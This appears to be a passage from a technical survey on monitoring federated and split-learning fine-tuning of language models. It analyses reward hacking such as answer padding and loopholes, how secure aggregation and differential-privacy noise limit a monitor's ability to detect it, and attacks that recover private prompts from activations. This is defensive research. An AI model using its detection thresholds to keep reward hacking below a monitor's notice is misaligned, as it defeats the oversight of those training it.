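Tao and colleagues fitted the weights *a* and the constant *c* before the federation began, using labeled updates from simulated clients of both kinds. During training, the server gives suspicious clients a smaller share of the average. If three equally large clients have trust factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the third client's share falls from 33% to 5%.

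The share of safe answers recovered to 84% when a probe checked only each client's final update, and to 89% when it checked the adapter after every local step. The highest share, 92%, came from having each client train an extra adapter used only for the probe and kept out of the global model. Older defenses, which mostly look for updates that differ from the rest, reached 62% at most.

These results have several limits. The probe works only if clients initialize their adapters from the same random seed used in the probe's training, and Tao and colleagues expect that each base model will need its own probe. They also trained the probe on different samples from the same datasets as the simulated clients, so it may have learned to recognize those datasets rather than harm in general. The probe's precision falls as the global model changes, so in the versions without the extra adapter, they freeze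 each client's trust factor after 20 of the 100 rounds. Reward hacking tends to build up during training, so a client could begin it in round 30 and still keep a good trust factor to the end.

Tao and colleagues did not test reward hacking, which would probably be harder to spot. Their clients had either ordinary or harmful data, which differ in subject and tone. A client whose owner chooses the longer answer slightly too often has the same sort of conversations as everyone else, and only some of the labels differ.

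Unlike a search for outliers, a probe compares each update with stored examples rather than with other clients' updates, so it could in principle detect a flaw that all clients share. To detect padding, a provider could try simulating clients on public preference pairs, giving half of them a length bonus, and training a probe to tell the two groups' adapters apart. Such a probe would recognize only flaws that someone had thought to simulate, and the provider would have to retrain it as the global model changed.

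## What do secure aggregation and differential privacy hide?

A server can test a single client's update for signs of reward hacking only if it receives that update. With secure aggregation, it receives only the sum of the clients' updates, and differential privacy adds noise to the result. Both methods hide individuals by design, including a client whose training has gone wrong, but they are less able to hide a problem that many clients share.

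### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose three clients hold the numbers 12, 5 and 20, and the server needs only the total, 37. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its own number and the other subtracts from its own. The first and second clients agree on 61, the first and third on 48, and the second and third on 30. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12.

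| Client | Private number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | +61, +48 | 21 |
| Second | 5 | −61, +30 | 74 |
| Third | 20 | −48, −30 | 42 |

The server adds 21, 74 and 42 to get 137, which wraps around to 37. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The server learns nothing from a number like 74 by itself, because the random masks make every value from 0 to 99 equally likely. Real clients round each number in the update to a whole number and then mask it in the same way.

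Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues developed this scheme with phone keyboards in mind (*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, 2016). The sum can reveal that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who.

Phones often lose their connection halfway through. If the third client disappears after agreeing on its masks, the server gets 21 + 74 = 95 instead of 17, because nothing cancels the 48 and the 30. Clients therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, and the remaining clients can supply enough pieces for the server to remove the leftover masks. But if the third client's message arrives late, the server could unmask it by computing 42 + 48 + 30, which wraps around to 20. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask. The other clients will help the server remove either the private mask or the shared ones, but never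 both for the same client.

Recovering from dropouts is slow. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of a prototype with 1,000 clients and 100,000 numbers per client. The server needed about five seconds of computation when nobody dropped out and three minutes when 10% did. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes Google's newest protocol, which needs only one message from most devices, so they don't have to stay online.

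### How a sum dilutes a problem

Suppose 1,000 clients take part in a round and 10 of them reward padding. Rewarding padding shifts a client's update in a direction that the server knows in advance, and each update's score is how far it lies in that direction. The scores of the other 990 clients vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of the 10 vary around 4.

A server that sees every update could flag all scores above 3. It would catch about eight of the ten affected clients and wrongly flag one or two others.

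With secure aggregation, the server can score only the average update. The ten clients raise the average score by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, while chance variation gives that average a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. The shift is therefore about 1.3 standard deviations, and an unaffected federation would produce an average at least that high in about one round in ten. With 100 affected clients, the shift is about 12.6 standard deviations, which is too large to be chance.

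In general, if *m* of *n* clients shift by *s* standard deviations each, the average shifts by

$$\frac{m}{n}\,s\,\sqrt{n} = \frac{ms}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of its own standard deviations. Ten affected clients among 10,000 produce a shift of only 0.4, but 1% of 10,000 clients produce a shift of 4. As a federation grows, a fixed number of faulty clients becomes harder to detect and a fixed share becomes easier.

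This calculation assumes that clients vary independently, but a news event or an exam season can change what many people ask in the same week. If such events typically move all clients' scores together by 0.1 standard deviations, the shift from 10 affected clients falls from 1.3 to 0.4, and the shift from 100 falls from 12.6 to 3.8. Adding more clients doesn't remove this shared variation.

Knowing the direction in advance matters even more. Suppose the server doesn't know it and checks only whether the average update is unusually long. If the roughly 4.2 million numbers in FedDPO's adapters vary randomly, independently and equally, even 100 affected clients would raise the squared length by only about a twentieth of its usual variation. The server could learn a direction from simulated clients, as Tao and colleagues did for harmful data.

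The server also needs an estimate of what the average would be without the fault. If nearly all clients have rewarded padding from the first round, the average is far from where it should be, but there is no clean round to compare it with. The baseline would have to come from simulations on public data.

The server can recover some detail by choosing which clients to sum together. If the ten affected clients all use the same version of an app, and the server sums the 50 clients with that version separately, the shift is 40/√50, or 5.7 standard deviations. This reduces privacy somewhat, because each of those clients is now hidden among 50 instead of 1,000.

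### Clipping and noise

Secure aggregation doesn't prevent the sum, or the trained model, from revealing something about one person, such as a rare phrase that only they use. User-level differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result about all of one person's data together. *DP-LAC* (2026) describes the standard procedure for federated fine-tuning of language models. Each client shrinks its update Δ<sub>k</sub> to a maximum length *C* if it is longer than that, and the system adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the sum:

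$$\sum_k \Delta_k \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, z^2C^2 I)$$

If the clipping length *C* is 5, an update of length 20 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one of length 3 stays the same. The noise in each number has a standard deviation of *z* times *C*, where *z* is the noise multiplier.

Clipping itself limits the effect of an isolated fault. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version, used for Google's phone keyboard, in which all clipped updates count equally. With equal weighting, the worker who made 14% of the comparisons in the FedBis data would have less than 2% of the weight among 53 clients.

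Xu and colleagues also tested a variant that adjusts *C* during training. Each client reports whether its update is within the current limit, and the server uses a noisy count of these reports to track the median length. This would give the server an estimate of the typical update length, but gradient length did not separate hacks from honest answers in the GRIFT experiments.

### The most that any test can detect

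Let *M*(*D*) be the noisy result when a certain client takes part and *M*(*D*′) the result when it does not. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

For any test for the client's presence, let *S* be the set of results that trigger an alarm. The probability on the right is then the false-alarm rate *A*, and the one on the left is the chance of detecting the client, so that chance is at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>*A* + δ. With ε = 1 and negligible δ, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the client at most about 13.6% of the time. A better statistic or a faster computer can't exceed this limit, because the inequality holds for every set *S*.

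The guarantee weakens for a group of clients. Three clients together have an effective ε of 3, and *e*<sup>3</sup> × 0.05 is slightly more than 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the server's chance of detecting them. The server may still fail to do so.

Deployed systems often have a larger ε. Xu and colleagues report ε = 5.13 for a Russian keyboard model, with δ at one in ten billion. With 5% false alarms, the formula gives a limit of about 8.5, which is useless as a probability. A more precise measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy or zCDP, gives a real limit. Its parameter is ρ. With Gaussian noise, one device can shift even the most informative statistic by at most √(2ρ) standard deviations over the whole training run. At 5% false alarms, the chance of detecting it is then at most

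$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{2\rho} - 1.645\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The Russian model had ρ = 0.32, so √(2ρ) is 0.8 and the limit is 20%.

Google's published values of ρ allow the same calculation for other keyboard models. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) gives the value for the first production model with a formal guarantee, which Google launched in February 2022. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares two more recent English models.

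| Keyboard model | ρ | Highest chance of detecting one device |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, 2022 | 0.81 | 35% |
| Russian, 2023 | 0.32 | 20% |
| English, older training system | 0.641 | 30% |
| English, new training system | 0.215 | 16% |

These limits apply to anyone who sees only the noisy results, but Google's server sometimes had access to more. Xu and colleagues trained more than twenty models, only two of them with secure aggregation. For the others, the server received clipped updates and added the noise itself, so it could technically have tested each update before adding the noise. Releasing the test results would have revealed something about the clients, so Google would have had to add noise to those results too.

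The newer system removes that option. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and a program inside a trusted execution environment trains the model. Google still calls this federated learning. Before uploading, each phone verifies that a public log lists the programs allowed to open its data. Staff see only what those programs release, so they can't run a new check on data they already hold. A provider that wants to look for padding has to write that check into the program before the phones upload anything.

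### How many clients show through the noise

Xu and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 7, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 7 clipping lengths. Each client can shift the sum by at most one clipping length. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a shift needs a shift of 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49 standard deviations. That is 2.49 × 7 = 17.4 clipping lengths, which takes 18 clients pushing at full strength in exactly the same direction. Google's rounds had at least 6,500 clients, so 18 is at most about 0.3% of a round.

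Few real clients would push that hard. If a preference for padding accounts for a tenth of each affected client's clipping length, the test needs 175 such clients, or 2.7% of the round. Unaffected clients also add variation. If each varies by a tenth of a clipping length along the same direction, the sum over 6,500 of them varies by about eight clipping lengths. The test then needs 27 full-strength clients or 266 at a tenth of that strength.

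Repeated rounds make a persistent problem easier to detect. If each round has fresh noise, the total push grows in proportion to the number of rounds *T*, but the noise grows only with √*T*. If we ignore the variation among unaffected clients, detection requires 17.4/√*T* full-strength clients per round, which is about four per round over 25 rounds or two over 100.

However, these cannot be the same few clients each time, because the system limits how often a device takes part. In the new system that Daly and colleagues describe, a device contributed to at most three of 5,000 rounds, with at least 1,822 rounds between contributions. A single faulty phone therefore has few chances to leave a trace, and differential privacy hides such isolated problems by design. A fault that recurs in new phones every round leaves a growing trace, which can remain visible despite differential privacy.

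Better control over participation can make widespread problems easier to see without weakening privacy. The older system let a device contribute up to eight times in 5,000 rounds, and would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 to match the guarantee that the new system achieved with 5.16. By the same calculation, the number of full-strength clients needed in one round falls from 24 to 13. These counts are approximate because Google's algorithm correlates the noise between rounds instead of drawing it independently each round.

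### Small federations hide less

When four hospitals train a model together, secure aggregation hides each one among only three others. If one hospital's update shifts by four standard deviations, the average shifts by two of its own standard deviations. A sum over so few clients also reveals more about their data. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Aggregator Cheats* that with four to six clients, the combined gradients of a language model still carried information about the distribution of the clients' data.

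Small federations can also tolerate less noise. The largest noise multiplier at which Zhu and colleagues could train stably was 0.0001, which they do not consider a practical form of differential privacy. Model size is part of the reason. Noise is added to every trained weight, so its total length is *z* × *C* × √*d* for *d* weights. With 8 billion weights, even a multiplier of 0.0001 gives noise about nine clipping lengths long, while one client's update is at most one. The keyboard models that Google trained in these two systems had at most about 10 million weights, and thousands of clients contributed to each round. An adapter with 4.2 million weights is similar in size, so a large federation of phones may be able to train one with comparable noise.

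### Checks on updates that stay hidden

Secure aggregation also hides broken updates. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a client could submit double its real values without the server noticing. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption makes it harder to apply even a simple limit on an update's length.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way around this by letting a client convince the server that a statement about a hidden update is true without revealing the update. In 2017, a single proof that the values were in range would have used more resources than the whole aggregation protocol, but the methods have since become much more efficient. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a system in which each client proves that its update's length and largest entry are within set limits. The server can exclude clients that fail and still finish the round. The system needs three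 exchanges of messages, while an earlier one with similar protection needs 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients.

Proofs can cover other parts of the process too. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) ties each proof to a particular training round, so a client cannot reuse an old one. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), a client can prove that it carried out a training step correctly. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning*, Xu, Zheng and Hua (2025) instead test whether the servers combine the updates correctly and draw the right noise.

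A valid proof doesn't show that the training data was correct. Suppose a hospital swaps its "preferred" and "rejected" columns. At the first DPO step, when the model still matches its reference, the swap exactly reverses the gradient. An update of (3, 4) becomes (−3, −4), which has the same length (5) and the same largest absolute entry (4), so both updates pass the limits on length and entry size. A proof of correct training would also succeed, because the hospital carried out the step correctly on the labels it had.

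*SLVR* (2025) goes further and tests what a hidden update does. Several parties compute jointly on encrypted pieces of the data, so none of them sees the whole. They compare the accuracy of each client's updated model with that of the previous global model, using other clients' validation data. The hospital with swapped columns would probably fail because its model would predict the others' preferences badly. But clients that all favor padding would pass one another's tests, and a client with unusual but legitimate preferences might fail. Running a large language model under this kind of encryption would also take a lot of computation.

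A proof aimed at one known fault might require less computation. A client could prove that its hidden update has only a small component in the direction associated with padding. That component is an inner product, a sum of the update's entries multiplied by fixed weights, and the proofs in *Armadillo* already reduce to a relation of this kind. The server would learn only whether each client passed, but it would regain most of its ability to detect a client that stands out by four standard deviations. It would still have to know the direction in advance, and none of these systems has yet used such a proof against reward hacking.

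## What does the server see in split learning?

In split learning, the server runs some of the model's layers, so it needs the client's intermediate results for every example. Federated averaging needs only the sum of the clients' updates, which lets cryptography hide each client's update from the server. A split-learning server therefore receives much more information about each prompt and answer, though it may never hold the complete model.

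### One training step

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to divide the model. In a two-part split, the client runs the first few layers and the server runs the rest. The server also computes the loss, so the client must send it the labels. When a language model learns to predict the next token, the labels are the text itself, shifted by one token, so sending them reveals the text to the server.

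In a U-shaped split, the client also runs the last layers and keeps the labels. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the client the first five layers and the last one. Suppose a clinic trains on a patient note this way. It runs the note through the first five layers and sends the server the activations, one vector per token. The server runs the middle layers and returns its own activations. The clinic runs the last layer and computes the loss by comparing the predictions with the real text. It then sends back a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the returned activations changed. The server passes this gradient backwards through its layers and returns another gradient, which the clinic uses to update the first five layers.

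| | Two-part split | U-shaped split |
|---|---|---|
| Client to server, forward pass | Activations and labels | Activations |
| Server to client, forward pass | Nothing | Activations from the middle layers |
| Who computes the loss | Server | Client |
| Client to server, backward pass | Nothing | Gradient for the middle layers' output |
| Server to client, backward pass | Gradient for the first layers' output | Gradient for the first layers' output |

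Both papers focus on training with known correct text, so where the reward would be computed has to be inferred. With DPO in a U-shaped split, the client holds the last layers, so it would compute the probabilities of both answers and the loss. With reinforcement learning, the client would generate each answer token by token with the server's help, score it with its own reward model, and send back gradients weighted by the score. The server would see the reward directly only if it ran the reward model.

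In split learning, a client that runs DPO on 80 answers of 200 tokens each, with 4,096 numbers per token, sends the server about 66 million activation values and as many gradient values. A FedDPO adapter has 4.2 million values. The split-learning values also arrive sorted by answer and token. *LightSplit* (2026) likewise notes that the server observes activations for each sample rather than aggregated updates.

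### Recovering prompts from activations

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, recovered prompts almost perfectly with a simple method. The server starts with random vectors in place of the words, runs them through its copy of the client's layers, and compares the result with the activations it received. It adjusts the vectors 2,000 times to shrink the difference, then replaces each with the nearest token in the vocabulary. On medical consultations averaging 112 tokens, average recall was at least 98% for six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Among the Falcon3 models, the smallest had the lowest average recall, at 92%, so larger models gave no extra protection.

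Keeping more layers on the client helps protect its text. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, attacked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered questions about company reports. They measured how closely the recovered text matched the original using BLEU, which compares word sequences and gives identical texts a score of 1.

| Layers the client holds at each end | Prompt recovery | Answer recovery |
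|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Answers stayed easier to recover because the server can approximate the rest of the calculation itself. It feeds the output of its middle layers into the original last layers, which differ only slightly from the fine-tuned ones.

Older results look more reassuring. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023) recovered 80% of tokens when the client ran two of RoBERTa-Large's 24 blocks, and 23% when it ran eight (*A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*). They used an earlier attack on an earlier kind of model, so 23% is probably not a safe estimate for current systems.

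### Recovering labels and preferences from gradients

During training, the server also handles gradients. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured how much more text these reveal to someone who watches the traffic and has the public weights of the client's layers. They split GPT-2 after the sixth of its twelve layers. The observer could recover 94.2% of the tokens from activations alone and 97.4% with gradients as well. The share of 32-token passages recovered without error rose much more, from 13.7% to 37.8%, because one wrong token is enough to exclude a passage. The token recovery rate matters more for oversight, since a reader can usually follow a text with one wrong token in twenty.

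In Jin and colleagues' U-shaped split, an attack that used both signals scored 95 to 100 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 for all four models and all three datasets they tried. They assumed that the server knew the client's current weights after every step. Without a search, the server could still apply its copy of the last layer to its own output, which alone scored 65 to 71 on counselling conversations. This score rose during training, because fine-tuning a model to predict the client's text also makes the server's copy better at predicting it.

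Gradients are especially revealing when the label is a simple category. Suppose a model gives a film review a 60% chance of being positive, and its last layer multiplies the activations by a weight vector *w*. The client returns the gradient (0.6 − *y*)*w*, where *y* is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. This is −0.4*w* for a positive review and 0.6*w* for a negative one, so the two gradients point in opposite directions.

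In *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training*, Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a 2021 language model, to classify reviews. The gradients fell into two groups that matched the labels. The activations were mixed at first but separated as the model learned. With LLaMA-2 7B, the best of three attacks scored 99.3% at inferring the labels, where guessing would score 50%. The server doesn't learn which group is positive, but it could work that out from one example with a known label.

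The same reasoning suggests that a server could recover preferences, although none of these experiments tried it. In DPO, the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers have opposite signs. A server that had recovered both answers and had a copy of the last layers could compute the gradient that would make each answer more likely, then check whether the client had returned that gradient or its reverse. In reinforcement learning, the size of the returned gradient would also show roughly how strongly the client had rewarded the answer. The client returns a separate gradient for each answer, so the ambiguity that hides rewards in a federated update does not arise.

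Without further protection, then, a split-learning provider that says it "cannot see" the text usually means that it has decided not to reconstruct it.

### What the defences cost

One defence is to add random noise to the activations before sending them. Jin and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned to sort banking requests into 77 categories.

| Defence | Accuracy | Text recovered (ROUGE-1) |
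|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 54.3% | |
| None | 70.9% | 97 |
| Noise on activations | 52.5% | 97 |
| Noise on the word vectors | 62.4% | 96 |
| PrivPair | 66.4% | 8 |

Adding noise to the activations eliminated the benefit of fine-tuning and protected nothing. Jin and colleagues explain that the server decodes the activations with the same model the client is training, so noise strong enough to prevent decoding also prevents training. Noise worked somewhat better in the RoBERTa experiments. With six blocks on the client, the strongest noise setting reduced the share of tokens recovered from 41% to 30%, but it also lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 86.1%.

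PrivPair, the paper's own method, gives the client two small extra networks. One distorts the activations before they leave, and the other translates the server's reply into a form the last layers can use. The client trains both on public text and never uploads them. However, the attacker's decoder had learned only from undistorted activations, so the score of 8 does not show how well a server could do with examples of distorted ones.

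Gu and colleagues instead train the client's first layers to discard information about the exact words, and train the last layers to differ more from their public versions. In their main test, average recovery of prompts and answers fell from 0.87 to 0.02, while answer quality dropped from 0.56 to 0.52 on a standard score. The extra computation slowed answering by 18% to 25% on two larger models.

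A defence can also protect some content better than the rest. Politis and Pappas mixed each activation with a decoy from earlier training data. The attacker recovered at most 1.5% of passages exactly, but still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens. Recovery of names dropped to 48% to 66%, while recovery of numbers stayed above 93%. A hospital using this defence would hide many of its patients' names but few of their numerical test results. The defence also made the model worse at predicting new text, raising perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 27% to 32%.

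Zmushko and colleagues found a way to hide gradients without losing accuracy, by using two servers that do not share data. To hide a gradient of 0.4, the client picks a large random number, say 50, and sends 50.4 to one server and −49.6 to the other. Each server passes its number back through the same layers. This step is linear, so averaging the two results gives exactly what 0.4 would have produced. A classifier that saw one server's share guessed the labels with at most 50.4% accuracy. The activations still leak. Protecting them as well reduced accuracy on LLaMA-2 from 97.4% to 95.8%, and the best attack's accuracy from 99.3% to 68.9%.

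### More to monitor, but perhaps no complete model

A server in federated averaging always has a complete global model to test, but in split learning this depends on the protocol. In Jin and colleagues' protocol, clients upload their first and last layers after each round, and the server averages them to get a full model. In sequential split learning, which Liu and colleagues also describe, each client passes its layers to the next client. The server may then hold only the middle layers, in which case it cannot generate an answer without a client's help.

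The server could attach the original first and last layers to its own and test the result. Whether this would reveal anything depends on which layers were trained. Jin and colleagues freeze the middle layers, so fine-tuning changes only the client's layers. If clients in such a system did not share those layers, the server would be testing the model as it was before fine-tuning.

During split-learning training, the server sees the activations for every answer. If all the answers in a GRPO group exploit the same flaw, the group contributes almost nothing to a federated update. In split learning, the returned gradients would also be close to zero, but the server would still have received the activations.

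### Classifiers on the passing activations

A server could screen clients' activations for harmful content without reconstructing any text. It might run harmful and harmless public prompts through a copy of the client's first layers and train a small classifier to tell the resulting activations apart. During fine-tuning, it would apply the classifier to each client's activations and record only how many requests were flagged.

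The closest test of this kind of monitoring in split learning is an attack. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to infer a blog post's author's gender from the representations that clients send to the server. It succeeded more often when it had more labelled examples. A monitor for harmful requests would work the same way with different labels. Zmushko and colleagues' results suggest that it could also detect what a model is learning, since activations separated by label as training went on. But none of these experiments tried to flag harmful requests or reward hacking.

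Evidence on reward hacking comes from ordinary training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* treats a growing share of outlier answers, measured inside the reward model, as a warning sign. A split-learning server could look for similar outliers in its middle layers, but those layers belong to the language model, not a reward model, so it is unknown whether the outliers would be as informative.

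The GRIFT method of Wang and colleagues, which sorts honest answers from hacks by their gradients, might transfer more directly. It needs a separate gradient for each answer, which the server could compute in its own layers from what the client returns. GRPO weights each answer's gradient by its relative reward, but GRIFT scales every gradient to the same length, so if the penalty for KL divergence is small, the weighting would affect only the gradient's sign. Someone would still have to identify which group of answers contains the hacks. The server can't see the text, so it would need public problems with planted loopholes, or clients willing to share some examples.

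Any classifier that can flag private content also reveals something about it. Suppose one user in 200 asks about self-harm, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. A flag then raises the chance that a particular user asked about self-harm from 0.5% to about 31%. This is sensitive information, even though more than two thirds of the flags would be wrong. Clients would also have to trust the server to run only the classifiers it had announced, because the server runs them on its own machines.

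Noise weakens monitoring as well as reconstruction. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, more noise made both the gender classifier and text recovery less successful. But if the noise is independent for each token, averaging the activations of a 200-token prompt reduces it about 14-fold, so a classifier might still recognise the subject of a prompt when many of its individual words can't be recovered.

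PrivPair would probably disable a monitor, because a classifier trained on ordinary activations would receive distorted ones. A client could help by sending the server distorted activations from some public prompts, labeled as harmful or harmless. If it also sent the prompts themselves, the server would have the examples it needs to train a decoder for the client's private text. Sending the labeled activations without the prompts would be safer, provided the server could not guess which public prompts the client had used.

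## What do client-reported training metrics show?

Clients can also report metrics from their own training, such as the average reward. These metrics contain no text, take only a few bytes to send and need almost no extra computation, because the training program usually calculates them anyway. A server without access to text or activations could therefore still monitor them, as engineers do in centralized training, but a client can report the same numbers whether its training is going well or failing.

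### Six common numbers and what can move them

The spread of rewards in this table is the standard deviation of the rewards for several answers to the same prompt.

| Change | A failure that could cause it | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls | The model memorizes a few preference pairs | This round's pairs are easier |
| Mean reward rises | The model has found a loophole | The model has improved, or the prompts are easier |
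| Spread of rewards shrinks | Every answer exploits the same flaw, or the answers have become nearly identical | The model has mastered its prompts, or cannot yet solve any of them |
| KL divergence rises | The model is moving toward text that the reward model scores wrongly | The client's subject needs a style unlike the starting model's |
| Answers get longer | The model pads its answers | Harder questions need more reasoning |
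| Sample count jumps | The app records each rating twice | A hospital opens a new ward |

The loss is probably the least useful of the six. With DPO it has almost no relation to answer quality, and with GRPO it need not reflect quality at all. Before a GRPO training step changes the weights, each answer adds its standardized reward to the loss, and these rewards sum to zero within every group, so the reported loss is zero plus any KL penalty, whether the answers are good or bad. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes a widely used library in which this loss was not zero because the library averaged over tokens, which gave long answers more weight. A client using that library could report a changing loss just because its answers had changed length.

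A low KL divergence does not rule out reward hacking. The metric combines every change in the model's probabilities into one number, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a model can adopt a flattering tone without raising that number much.

Reading several metrics together narrows the possible explanations. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt drops to zero for every prompt. If the mean reward is 0, the client's model solves nothing. If it is 1, every answer passes, whether or not it is a legitimate solution. If it is in between, the model always passes some prompts and always fails the rest. For answer length, Verma suggests tracking the number of tokens per correct answer, which rises when answers get longer but no more of them are right.

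Verma also found that most failing runs showed warning signs 30 to 100 training steps before the reward visibly broke down. For clients that train for five steps per round, that would be 6 to 20 rounds of warning. But these were centralized runs, and he could check each warning against the model's output.

### Fed-GRPO weights clients by their spread

Some servers also use these numbers to control training. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-GRPO*, argue that the number of examples is a poor measure of how much a client can contribute. A large client may have already mastered its problems, in which case all its answers earn the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from them. A smaller client with a mixture of passes and fails has more to teach. Fed-GRPO therefore weights each client by the spread of its rewards, σ<sub>k</sub>, averaged over its prompts:

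$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The server also calculates the average of the clients' mean rewards, μ, and the standard deviation of those means, *s*. It broadcasts both, and each client uses them to decide how much weight to give each of its prompts in the next round:

$$\omega_q = 1 + \lambda \tanh\left(\frac{\mu - \bar r_q}{s}\right)$$

Here *r̄*<sub>q</sub> is the client's mean reward on prompt *q*. With λ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the weights range from 0.5 to 1.5. The weighting thus emphasizes prompts where the client scores below the federation's average.

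Guo and colleagues based this design on a diagnostic run with ordinary federated averaging. They divided MATH, a set of competition problems, among five clients, with one difficulty level per client, and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 12 rounds of five steps. Within a round, the clients' spreads differed by up to a factor of four. Local training left more than 96.2% of the model's parameters unchanged, and clients with larger spreads changed more of them.

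Fed-GRPO reached an average accuracy of 39.06% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.10% for federated averaging and 40.21% for centralized training. Weighting by spread accounted for 0.91 points of the gain. The model had little chance to hack its reward in these experiments, because the reward only compared the final answer with the known one. Each client also trained for only 60 steps, and Guo and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, so their results would not show a late decline.

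### How a loophole gains and then loses weight

Guo and colleagues did not test what their weighting does when a client's reward has a loophole, so the effect has to be inferred from the formula. If each answer passes with probability *p*, the mean reward is *p*. The mean of the squared rewards is also *p*, because 1 and 0 are their own squares. The variance is therefore *p* − *p*², and the spread is

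$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is largest at *p* = 0.5. Three clients with equal amounts of data would get these weights:

| Success rate | Spread | Weight in Fed-GRPO | Weight in federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 33.3% |

The client at 0.5 may be learning its subject or may be halfway to learning a loophole, and the client at 1 may have mastered its problems or may be exploiting the loophole every time. If one client climbs from 0.1 to 1 by learning a loophole while two others stay at 0.1, its weight rises from 33% to 45% at the halfway point and then falls to zero.

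By then, the client has already had its greatest influence on the global model, during the rounds when it was learning the loophole. The zero weight also changes little, because the client then has almost nothing to send. The weight may not stay at zero, because the next global model averages in other clients' training and will probably exploit the loophole less consistently. If that model passes 80% of the time at that client, the spread returns to 0.4 and the client regains its influence.

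The formula for the spread is exact only if every prompt has the same success rate. A client that always exploits half of its prompts and never passes the other half has a mean reward of 0.5 but a spread of zero.

A broken grader could do more lasting damage than a loophole. Suppose a client's answer checker breaks and passes a random half of all answers. The spread of that client's rewards is then 0.5, the highest possible for a pass/fail reward, and it stays there because the model cannot learn to do better. Fed-GRPO would keep giving the greatest weight to a client whose rewards contain no useful training signal.

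When one client learns a loophole, the broadcast statistics can change how other clients train. For example, if five clients have mean rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, an honest client gives a prompt that it solves a quarter of the time about 1.8 times the weight of one that it solves half the time. If one of the clients at 0.5 learns a loophole and its mean reward jumps to 1, the average and standard deviation across clients both rise, and that ratio falls to about 1.3. The honest clients then concentrate less on their hardest prompts, although their own data has not changed.

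### FGRPO weights clients by their progress

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FGRPO*, use improvement in the mean reward instead of its spread. Each client uploads its mean reward *R*<sub>i</sub> from the last few training steps of the round. The server compares this with the client's own baseline φ<sub>i</sub>, a moving average of its earlier rewards, and divides the difference by an estimate of how much that client's reward usually fluctuates, *v*<sub>i</sub>:

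$$h_i = \frac{R_i - \varphi_i}{v_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{h_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ falls from 2.5 toward 1.5 during training, which increasingly favors the clients that improve most. Comparing each client with its own past prevents clients with easy problems from dominating just because their rewards are high. On Open-R1, a collection of reasoning problems, FGRPO beat the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

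This method would handle the random grader better, since a reward that only fluctuates shows no progress on average. But a newly found loophole looks like excellent progress. Suppose three clients each have a fluctuation estimate of 0.1 and rewards that are 0.20, 0.02 and 0 above their baselines. At τ = 1.5, their weights are 64%, 19% and 17%. If the first client's gain came from a loophole, it would still supply almost two thirds of the update.

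The boost ends soon after the reward stops rising, because the newest reward makes up 80% of the baseline in the main experiments. The client's share then returns to normal, whereas Fed-GRPO would reduce it to zero. Chen and colleagues rewarded answers for matching a known reference, so their results do not show how often a loophole would cause such a jump.
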